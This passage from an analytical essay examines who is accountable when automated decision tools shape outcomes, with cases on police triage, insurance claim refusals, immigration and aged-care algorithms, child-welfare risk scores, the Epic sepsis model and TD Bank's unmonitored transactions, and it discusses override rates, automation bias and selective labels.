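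McFadzien, the Cambridge criminologist who created the tool, and colleagues described its development in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (2020). They compared 522 randomly selected solved offences with 482 unsolved ones, looking for differences in the evidence available at the end of the preliminary investigation. They then tested the model on another 931 cases and on a further 7,947. The model identified almost all the cases that police were likely to solve, while predicting that most cases would go unsolved. Among offences that police did not solve, the share selected for further work fell from 73% to 22%.

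For a force with too few detectives, this is a considerable gain. Of every 100 investigations that would have led nowhere, it could avoid about 51 more than before and spend the time on other work. McFadzien and Sherman (2021) argue in *Hold them or fold them* that wider use could free far more time for pursuing serious violence. Police forces cannot fully investigate every minor assault, and officers were already dropping some of them on their own judgement. A consistent rule based on thousands of past cases may well be fairer than a decision that depends on the mood of the sergeant on duty.

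But "almost all" still leaves some victims out. If a force received 1,000 solvable assaults a year and a tool picked out 95% of them, the police would drop 50 cases they could have solved. Within the range of offences it covers, the tool ranks cases by how likely they are to be solved rather than by how badly someone was hurt. Someone attacked on a street without cameras or witnesses is therefore at a disadvantage, even if no officer intends it. Once a force follows the scores, it also loses the easiest way of noticing mistakes, because an offence that nobody investigates will usually stay unsolved, just as the tool predicted.

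Even when a tool only advises the official who signs, its buyer may be relying on that official to follow the advice most of the time. The *Specification Schedule* for British police software of this type, published on the government's Contracts Finder website, asks for "an indication for an investigator to investigate or not to investigate". One of its stated aims is to significantly reduce the number of investigations in cases with no suspect, no CCTV, no prospect of evidence and no sign that the victim or caller is vulnerable. The buyer can achieve that only if investigators usually follow the indication, because the number of investigations would hardly fall if they overrode most of the indications not to investigate.

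The Kent case therefore supports the view that responsibility moves to those who set the rules. Senior people chose to pursue fewer cases and approved a method for selecting them. They are unusually easy to identify because McFadzien and Sherman thank the chief constable, his former deputy and several superintendents by name for helping to develop and introduce the tool. An investigator who never received an assault case had no control over its outcome and can't fairly be blamed for it.

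The evidence gives less support to the idea that nobody is responsible. The force knew in advance that it would drop most of these cases and could estimate how many of them would be solvable, so it knew enough to answer for the policy. The idea is more plausible for the office that gradually went from nine cases an hour to twelve, at least until somebody looks at the backlog.

Most of the published evidence on EBIT comes from people who built it or worked with the force, and it covers how well the tool predicts, not how victims fared. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists similar tools built for Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset. A force could estimate how many solvable cases its ranking leaves uninvestigated by investigating a random sample of low-scoring cases and counting how many it solves.

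## Can the person who receives the case disagree with the system?

An investigator in Kent cannot be held responsible for an assault case they never received, but many disputes about responsibility concern people who did receive the case and signed the decision. Their signature shows they were responsible only if they could have decided otherwise. Most organisations formally allow reviewers to override the software. Whether reviewers can do so in practice depends on how much time they have, what information they can see, how much work it takes to record a disagreement, and what happens to them if they disagree and are wrong.

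The evidence on how often staff follow these systems seems to conflict. Spanish police keep about 95% of the risk ratings that software gives them in domestic violence cases, whereas American child-protection workers have often gone against their software's scores.

### Automation bias

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the experimental research on over-reliance. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system did not point out (errors of omission).

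Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both errors largely to attention. Someone with several tasks tends to pay less attention to whatever the automation appears to be handling. This is sensible up to a point, because checking a system that is nearly always right takes time from other work. But the habit continues when the system is wrong. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. DBS lists training and guidance among its safeguards against over-reliance, but it should probably not expect much from either.

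Much of this research comes from aviation and process control, often in simulators, so the size of the effect in casework is uncertain. It does suggest that people become complacent mainly when several tasks compete for their attention. A manager who doubles a reviewer's caseload should therefore expect more of these errors and has less reason to treat them as the reviewer's personal failing.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

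Even an unbiased reviewer cannot disagree with the system if they have too little time to examine the case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system called PXDX at Cigna, the American health insurer. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch. According to company records that ProPublica examined, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

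At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, so the company cannot have expected its doctors to open the patients' files. Romanchuk and Bondar had this kind of workload in mind when they wrote about a responsibility vacuum.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as simple sorting software, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a refusal does not deny anyone care, although it can leave a patient with the bill.

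Part of this defence is reasonable. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to add. But then the people who compiled the list in effect decided the claim, and they have more to explain than the doctor who signed. If some patients did have an unusual need for the test, 1.2 seconds was too short to find out. Either way, the signature is poor evidence of a medical judgement.

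Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### One click to accept

The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) for people it might detain or remove from the country. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the tool applies "business rules" to prioritise enforcement cases and recommend steps such as detention, removal or cutting off access to services.

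The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) described training manuals that the Home Office had released after a long freedom-of-information dispute. Officials who rejected a recommendation, such as one to pursue someone's return, had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, but they could accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. The Home Office told the newspaper that the tool followed rules and did not learn from data, that it made work more efficient by prioritising cases, and that a person remained responsible for each decision.

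When officials have to explain why they override a system, managers can learn where its rules go wrong, and officials are less likely to override it on a whim. But officials don't have to explain accepting a recommendation, so one who has a full queue and thinks the recommendation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right can save several minutes by accepting it. Anyone who investigates later can examine the reasoning only of officials who disagreed with the system, because those who agreed recorded none. Asking for one sentence in both cases would be fairer, though officials would soon have a stock sentence for accepting.

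On 18 August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that caseworkers receive unclear and inconsistent guidance, and that "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Officials used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly.

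Privacy International asked the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools, and Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. The ICO had already issued a formal warning over the tagging programme itself after an earlier complaint by the group. But the manuals show only how the screen works, not how much it influences officials. Measuring that would require comparing how often officials reject recommendations with and without the writing requirement.

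### Having to explain a disagreement

Staff may have to justify disagreeing with a system even when the screen has no text box for their reasons. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used in their jobs. They distinguish three roles for such a system. As an assistant, it supports a worker who still makes the decision. As an arbiter, it makes the decision, and a worker explains it to the customer. As a manager, it directs the work or makes recommendations that everyone expects the worker to follow.

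In the manager role, workers had to justify departing from the system but not following it. A recruiting director said of the software's recommendations, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." No feature of the software required this. Staff may therefore rarely override recommendations, even when the software makes overriding as easy as accepting, because their colleagues treat the recommendation as the normal choice.

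Where the system acted as an arbiter, bank staff told customers that their loans had been refused, often without knowing why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters. The managers' experience suggested that the system had misjudged these customers, but they had few ways to record the circumstances or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has shifted to the system. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but it occurs in ordinary conversations with customers and does not require an accident.

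The interviews are better at showing how these pressures work than how common they are. The software assistants were all in health care, the arbiters in finance, and the managers in fields such as scheduling and recruitment, so the doctors may have felt free to disagree because the software was only an assistant, or because they were doctors. Pressure to comply did not always succeed. A crew member at a chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred.

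### The assessors who may not override

In Australia, the government removed the override for assessors who examine older people's need for help at home. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the results of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Since 1 November 2025, the assessor enters the answers into the tool, one algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels, and a second sets the person's priority. HelloCare (2025) reported that the health department insists the funding algorithm is a set of rules and not AI.

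The law still names a human decision-maker. In internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials explained that an assessment delegate decides the funding level but must use the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the delegate provides a check. The delegate's decision consists of running the algorithm and confirming that the information entered accurately represents the person.

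On that account, delegates are responsible for the answers, and whoever wrote the rules is responsible for the funding level that follows from them. This division would be fair if the answers contained everything relevant, but assessors can also write free-text notes, which help them write a support plan afterwards but are not used by the algorithm. A delegate may therefore record a good reason for more care and have no power to act on it when the tool sets the funding. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Assessors do supply the input, so his statement is accurate, but it does not address whether they can change the result.

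The government had a serious reason for the change. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the senators that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they approved as many as 60% at that level. If assessors could override the tool freely, some of these differences would probably return.

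An algorithm that treats everyone consistently can still be consistently wrong about some conditions, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. By the time of the hearing, people had asked for about 800 internal reviews. The department had completed 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. The people who asked for reviews already thought their result was wrong, so this percentage cannot be applied to all assessments. The officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result.

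When results look wrong, responsibility can return to the assessors. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, a highly critical article in The Medical Republic, reported that the department attributed inappropriate results to what assessors had entered. The department later let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but not overrule its result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps if somebody entered a wrong answer by mistake. But an assessor who believes that every answer is right and the funding level is wrong could change the level only by entering an answer they do not believe. The records would then show a corrected answer and no disagreement with the algorithm, and the assessor would be responsible for a false entry.

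The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock jointly sponsored a bill to restore the override, which the Senate passed on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite reported that the bill would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since November 2025. The governing Labor party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that Rae promised the government would devise its own form of human oversight instead.

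The bill had not changed the law by 26 October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, published a report on the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors still had no authority to replace its decisions. He recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so he bases his case for the override more on fairness and accountability than on an error rate.

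The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also said the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The government has ordered an independent review of both algorithms and expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for a law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises a report by the broadcaster ABC.

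The delegates are the clearest case of staff who sign a decision without being responsible for its outcome. They can fairly be held accountable for asking the right questions and entering the answers correctly, but not for the funding level, because the government made sure they could not change it.

### What a low override rate can mean

Most cases are less clear because staff may override the system but rarely do. In Spain, when a woman reports abuse by a partner, police ask her a set of standard questions. A system called VioGén turns her answers into a risk rating, from negligible to extreme, which affects how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the rating if they think she is in greater danger. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

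The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (2024) cited a review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that a low rating can be disastrously wrong, but not how often an attentive officer could have known it was wrong, because killings are rare and many women with low ratings come to no further harm.

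The 95% is often taken as proof that officers defer to the system, but careful officers would also keep 95% of the ratings if 95% were right. The claims agency can illustrate this. Suppose its software now recommends an outcome for each of the 100 claims that staff review, either to pay the claim as submitted or to correct it. Suppose also that 90 of these recommendations are right and 10 are wrong. Three reviewers might deal with them as follows:

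| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and finds every mistake | 10% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Reads nothing and overrides 10 at random | 10% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 18 |
| Reads nothing and accepts everything | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 18 on average. The second also does worse than the third, who never overrides. A manager who set a target of 10% overrides to prove that staff were thinking for themselves could easily get the second kind of reviewer.

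The two middle columns are more informative because a reviewer who exercises judgement overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones, while a reviewer who defers or guesses overrides both equally often. But organisations rarely know which recommendations were wrong, so they can rarely fill in those columns. The override rate is more informative alongside other facts, such as review time. Cigna's doctors might have been right to sign nearly every refusal, but at 1.2 seconds each they could not have noticed the exceptions.

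### Workers who went against the score

Call screeners at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a screener who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a software fault had miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so screeners had been seeing some wrong scores without knowing it. This made it possible to compare how they responded to right and wrong scores.

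In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records themselves. Many of the errors were mild, and the screeners did not catch all of them, but on average they behaved more like the first reviewer in the table than like the other two.

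Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed screeners. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points, which would be very unlikely if they had simply followed the score. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The 20-point figure comes from a simulation, because the county never let the tool decide alone, and the smaller gap does not by itself prove that the screeners' decisions protected children better.

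*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, reports that senior workers were far more likely than others to send a case for investigation, even at the same risk score. This is further evidence that screeners do not simply defer to the score, but it also means that a family's chance of being investigated depends partly on which screener takes the call.

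In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a machine-generated risk score from 1 to 20. These teams looked at the score only after they had reviewed the family's history and the new report and discussed whether to investigate. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, on average.

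Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision. When a score matched what the team already thought, members accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and when a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away. For example, one team closed a report that scored 19 after arguing that the tool could not take account of details about how the parents treated the child.

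A statistical test found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is compatible with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence than the test because they record what team members said when they saw the score.

The teams acted independently of the tool, but they did not always understand it well. Some members admitted they had not read the training material, and some assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not. A team that never questions a score it agrees with, and usually finds a reason to dismiss one it disagrees with, is hardly using the score. The teams made their own decisions and can answer for them, but the transcripts do not show whether they would have made better ones by paying more attention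 to the tool.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in a 14-month randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors in one group saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities grew. A useful score ought to change some decisions, so this kind of influence is compatible with good judgement.

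In Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. They made a hypothetical decision about school teachers' contracts, with a prediction from one source or the other. The result held in samples of 605 and 904 people, and then in a sample of 1,345 civil servants. The second sample followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants might still have relied too heavily on both kinds of advice. They also had no queue of other cases waiting, so the experiments do not show whether reviewers under pressure will check an algorithm's output.

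### Why the findings differ

The child-welfare workers had much of the time, information and authority that staff in the other cases lacked. The Colorado teams spent 12 minutes on a report and had formed a view before seeing the score, whereas Cigna's doctors spent about a second and saw a refusal ready to sign. The screeners in Allegheny County could examine the allegations and the family's history, while the American bank staff often did not know why the system had refused a loan. The law gave child-welfare workers the decision, but it left Australian assessors deciding funding in name only.

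The effort of overriding seems to matter less than the other factors when staff are confident in their own information. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to go against the highest scores and still did so. A Home Office official who has to write a short explanation may face a smaller obstacle, but may also have less time and less reason to be confident. The consequences of overriding can encourage or discourage it. One team in Colorado worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". A worker who closes a high-scoring report about a child who is later hurt would be in a similar position to the radiologists whom mock jurors judged more harshly when the system had flagged the case correctly.

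These comparisons cannot establish which condition matters most, because the workplaces differ in several ways at once. Journalists and campaigners also looked into Cigna and the Home Office because they suspected a problem, whereas the American counties opened their work to researchers. Agencies that do so may well take more care than most. The workers in Colorado also knew that researchers were recording them. These cases therefore do not show that child-welfare staff in general think more independently than insurance staff.

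An organisation can find out how its reviewers behave without waiting for a software fault. The claims agency could withhold the recommendation in a random tenth of the claims it reviews, as Northampton County in effect did with its scores, and compare the decisions. A large difference would show that the recommendation influences reviewers, but not whether it improves their decisions. To find out whether it does, the agency would have to ask experienced staff to decide a sample of claims again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. It could then count how many wrong recommendations the original reviewers had overridden, and how many right ones. With only about 10 wrong recommendations a week, the agency would need several months of claims before it could judge a single reviewer from these counts. Until then, a low override rate would be a weak reason to blame that reviewer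 for deferring.

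## Who answers for the cases that were never flagged?

Override rates and review times only cover claims that reached a reviewer. In the agency with 1,000 claims a week, 900 never do. If one of those 900 contains a serious error, no reviewer or review notes can help explain it, and the error may never be discovered. The organisation can hardly hold anyone accountable for an error it does not know about.

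### Outcomes for reviewed cases only

The agency can learn whether a claim was correct only by reviewing it. Each week it finds 30 errors and 70 correct claims, but it doesn't know how many of the other 900 claims contain errors. The number is 20 in this example, but a real agency would not have that figure.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in machine learning, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. In its bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done, and the released ones are not a random sample because judges chose them. Medicine has an older version of the problem, called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If only some patients get the definitive examination,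 and doctors choose which ones, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong.

The agency can work out from its reviews that 30% of flagged claims contain a serious error, but not what share of all errors it finds. If the data team tested the model only on claims with known outcomes, the model would seem to have caught 30 out of 30 errors, when it actually caught 30 out of 50.

Retraining can make this worse. Suppose that 12 of the 20 missed errors are in claims from people who rent out a room, and that no claim from this group scores highly enough for review. If the data team counted every unreviewed claim as correct when building the next model, the training data would show no errors in this group, and the new model would score its claims even lower. If the team left out unreviewed claims instead, the new model would have no claims from this group to learn from. Either way, reviewers could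 go on finding errors in 30% of the claims they open, so the monthly report would show nothing wrong.

Statisticians have methods for correcting selective labels, but these depend on assumptions, such as that reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same recorded details do not differ in other ways that matter. This assumption fails if people choose which cases to review using information that is never recorded, such as a caller's tone of voice. Ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

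Another common assumption is that every case had some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this is rarely reasonable, because people never pick the cases that look easy to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs both assumptions to reach a single answer. Without them, it can give only partial results, and only for some measures of error.

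A strict threshold breaks the second assumption completely. The claim ranked 500th had no chance of review, so the reviewed claims cannot show how often claims like it are wrong. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as having to evaluate a system with data collected under the decision process one wants to improve.

### Sampling the 900

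The agency can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims. Every unflagged claim then has the same chance of review, regardless of its score or what staff think of it, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate among all 900.

The sample has to be fairly large because errors are rare. If 20 of 900 unflagged claims are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about one error on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. A manager who finds no errors can't conclude that the system misses almost nothing. If 6% of unflagged claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones would still be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so by the usual standard a rate of about 6% remains possible. That would be some 50 of the 900 claims, more than the 30 errors the agency finds.

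As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*:

| Unflagged claims sampled | Errors found on average | Rate still possible if none found | Errors still possible among 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 6% | about 50 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3% | about 27 |
| 300 | 6.7 | 1% | about 9 |

A sample of 300 would probably find about seven errors. Allowing for chance, seven would mean the agency misses between about 8 and 43 errors a week. That range is wide, but the director, who had no figure before the sample, could use it to estimate that the system finds between about 40% and 80% of serious errors.

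Three hundred reviews would take the whole team three weeks, so the agency would have to spread them out. If reviewers checked ten random unflagged claims each week instead of the ten lowest-ranked claims in the top 100, they would reach 300 after 30 weeks. If each of the dropped claims had about a 10% chance of error, the agency would miss about one error a week among them and find one among the random claims every four or five weeks. Over the 30 weeks it would find about 23 fewer errors. At the agency's figure of 1,000 per missed error, that would cost about 23,000.

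The operations manager bears this cost if senior staff judge the review team by the errors it finds. The budget holder could instead pay for ten extra reviews a week. At 50 each, these would cost 15,000 over the same period, which would be cheaper for the agency than taking reviews from flagged claims. But each of the two has a reason to let the other bear the cost of the sample, because the money would come from different budgets.

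Random checks also burden claimants, since about 293 of the 300 people checked would have correct claims and have given no particular reason for suspicion. If the random checks replaced flagged ones, though, about 270 other people with correct claims would avoid a review, so the number of needless checks would hardly change.

In return, the data team would get examples from parts of the caseload the model has never learned about, though seven errors are few to learn from. Outsiders could also ask better questions. MPs were able to ask whether DWP's targeted reviews did better than chance only because DWP separately tests a random sample of Universal Credit claims.

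### The Epic sepsis model

An organisation can sometimes find the cases its system missed without sampling unflagged cases, because the outcome appears in its records anyway. For example, a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, will usually become visibly ill even if the software misses them.

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scored patients on their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of one large hospital. At the threshold examined, it raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Alerting on 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases,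 so the model's 33% was only a little better than chance.

A hospital that examined only its alerts would have found that most were false alarms. To find the missed patients, it would also have had to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert. Hospitals had these records, but many seem not to have used them this way. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally.

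These results are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which is no longer current. Later studies of that version produced widely varying results. Researchers often measure such models by the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients, and reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites.

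Wong and colleagues then tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, without relying on the vendor's figures. The second version was clearly better, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

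The study also found that, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the same software needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its patients with sepsis. Someone at each hospital therefore has to answer for the local threshold, however good the model is.

Even a well-chosen threshold does not cover every patient. The second version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then but had no blood count result. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. But these patients became ill soon after arriving, when staff were probably examining them anyway. Doctors and nurses also keep a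 duty of care to patients who are not flagged, whereas a benefit claim that is not flagged may have nobody assigned to it.

Selective labels also remain a problem, though a smaller one. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the misses exclude any patient whom both the software and the staff overlooked. Alerts may also prompt staff to order more tests and antibiotics, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Wong and colleagues offer some reassurance here, because they found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals switched models.

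According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Managers at organisations using the first version may have local results that justify keeping it, since it did reasonably well at some sites. If they have never checked, they can't easily blame the vendor for the patients it misses, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites six independent evaluations to support its statement that the first version performed poorly.

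### What TD Bank did not monitor

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, the unflagged cases included most of the bank's business. American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Large banks do this with software that applies rules called scenarios. A scenario might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than a certain amount of cash within five days. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to investigate further or file a report.

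In October 2024 the bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty to federal charges over this system. The failure was in the monitoring rules, and a better machine-learning model would not have helped with transactions that the bank never put through the system.

According to the Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), from about 2011 the bank did not monitor most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, or domestic automated clearing house payments, which include wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left more than 14.6 billion transactions unmonitored, worth over $18.3 trillion. These were 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value.

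Most of that money was presumably legitimate. Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank, and the largest relied mainly on cash, which was outside the biggest monitoring gaps. One man brought large amounts of cash to the counter and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. But in 2011 the bank had also switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust them and switch them back on, but left them off until late 2022.

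The bank told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. But the two existing scenarios it applied raised alerts when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, and Zelle customers could move only $10,000 in 30 days. The Justice Department concluded that these scenarios covered activity that effectively could not happen.

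Many people knew about the gaps. Staff proposed monitoring domestic clearing house payments in 2012, and an executive in the global anti-money-laundering group rejected the idea. Another employee raised the matter in 2019 and 2020 without success. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the officer in charge of day-to-day compliance had heard by 2017 that the bank did not usually monitor cheques. The bank's annual assessments later wrongly recorded domestic clearing house payments as covered. From August 2023 executives saw at least four presentations showing how much more a replacement system would detect, but did not tell regulators.

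The boards knew less. They had heard about audit findings and inadequate staffing, but FinCEN found no evidence that they learned of the monitoring gaps themselves until late in the period. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings, so some of this account rests only on FinCEN's findings.

This partly resembles the separation of authority and capacity that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The staff who understood the gaps could not close them. The compliance officer had no direct authority over the head of technology, who ran the monitoring system. The compliance officer also believed that technology was someone else's job. But the executive who turned down the 2012 proposal had heard about the gap and had the power to act. Senior executives also required flat budgets, so they can answer for the pressure to save money even if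 they never saw a list of unmonitored transactions.

The sanctions fell mostly on the organisation. The bank agreed to a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported a further civil penalty of $1.3 billion from FinCEN, plus $450 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve, which the authorities would credit against the other amounts. The bank also accepted five years' probation and outside monitors.

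What happened to individuals depended on how close they were to the laundering. Prosecutors had charged more than two dozen people over the three schemes, including two bank insiders, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank had removed its compliance officer in May 2023, and the global head of anti-money laundering also left that post in 2023. The attorney general said the investigation was continuing and no individual was off limits. FinCEN required an independent review of which employees had taken part in the failures or not reported them to their superiors. It also required a consultant to search past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported, which amounts to checking unflagged cases very late and at great expense.

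### Testing below the threshold

Banks routinely look for missed cases with below-the-line testing. Suppose a monitoring rule raises an alert when a customer deposits $10,000 in cash within five days. Analysts investigate a sample of customers who deposited between $8,000 and $10,000 as if they had triggered alerts. If hardly any turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is probably low enough. If analysts would have reported a fair number of them, the bank lowers the threshold and tests again below the new one.

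In early 2018 an American bank settled a case with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped below-threshold testing. TD Bank's compliance officer told an internal committee that TD, unlike that bank, tested below the threshold of every scenario. By then TD had effectively stopped too, citing competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022 it tested one of about 40 scenarios. The officer's statement shows that the bank knew how to look for cases it had missed, which makes the lack of testing harder to excuse.

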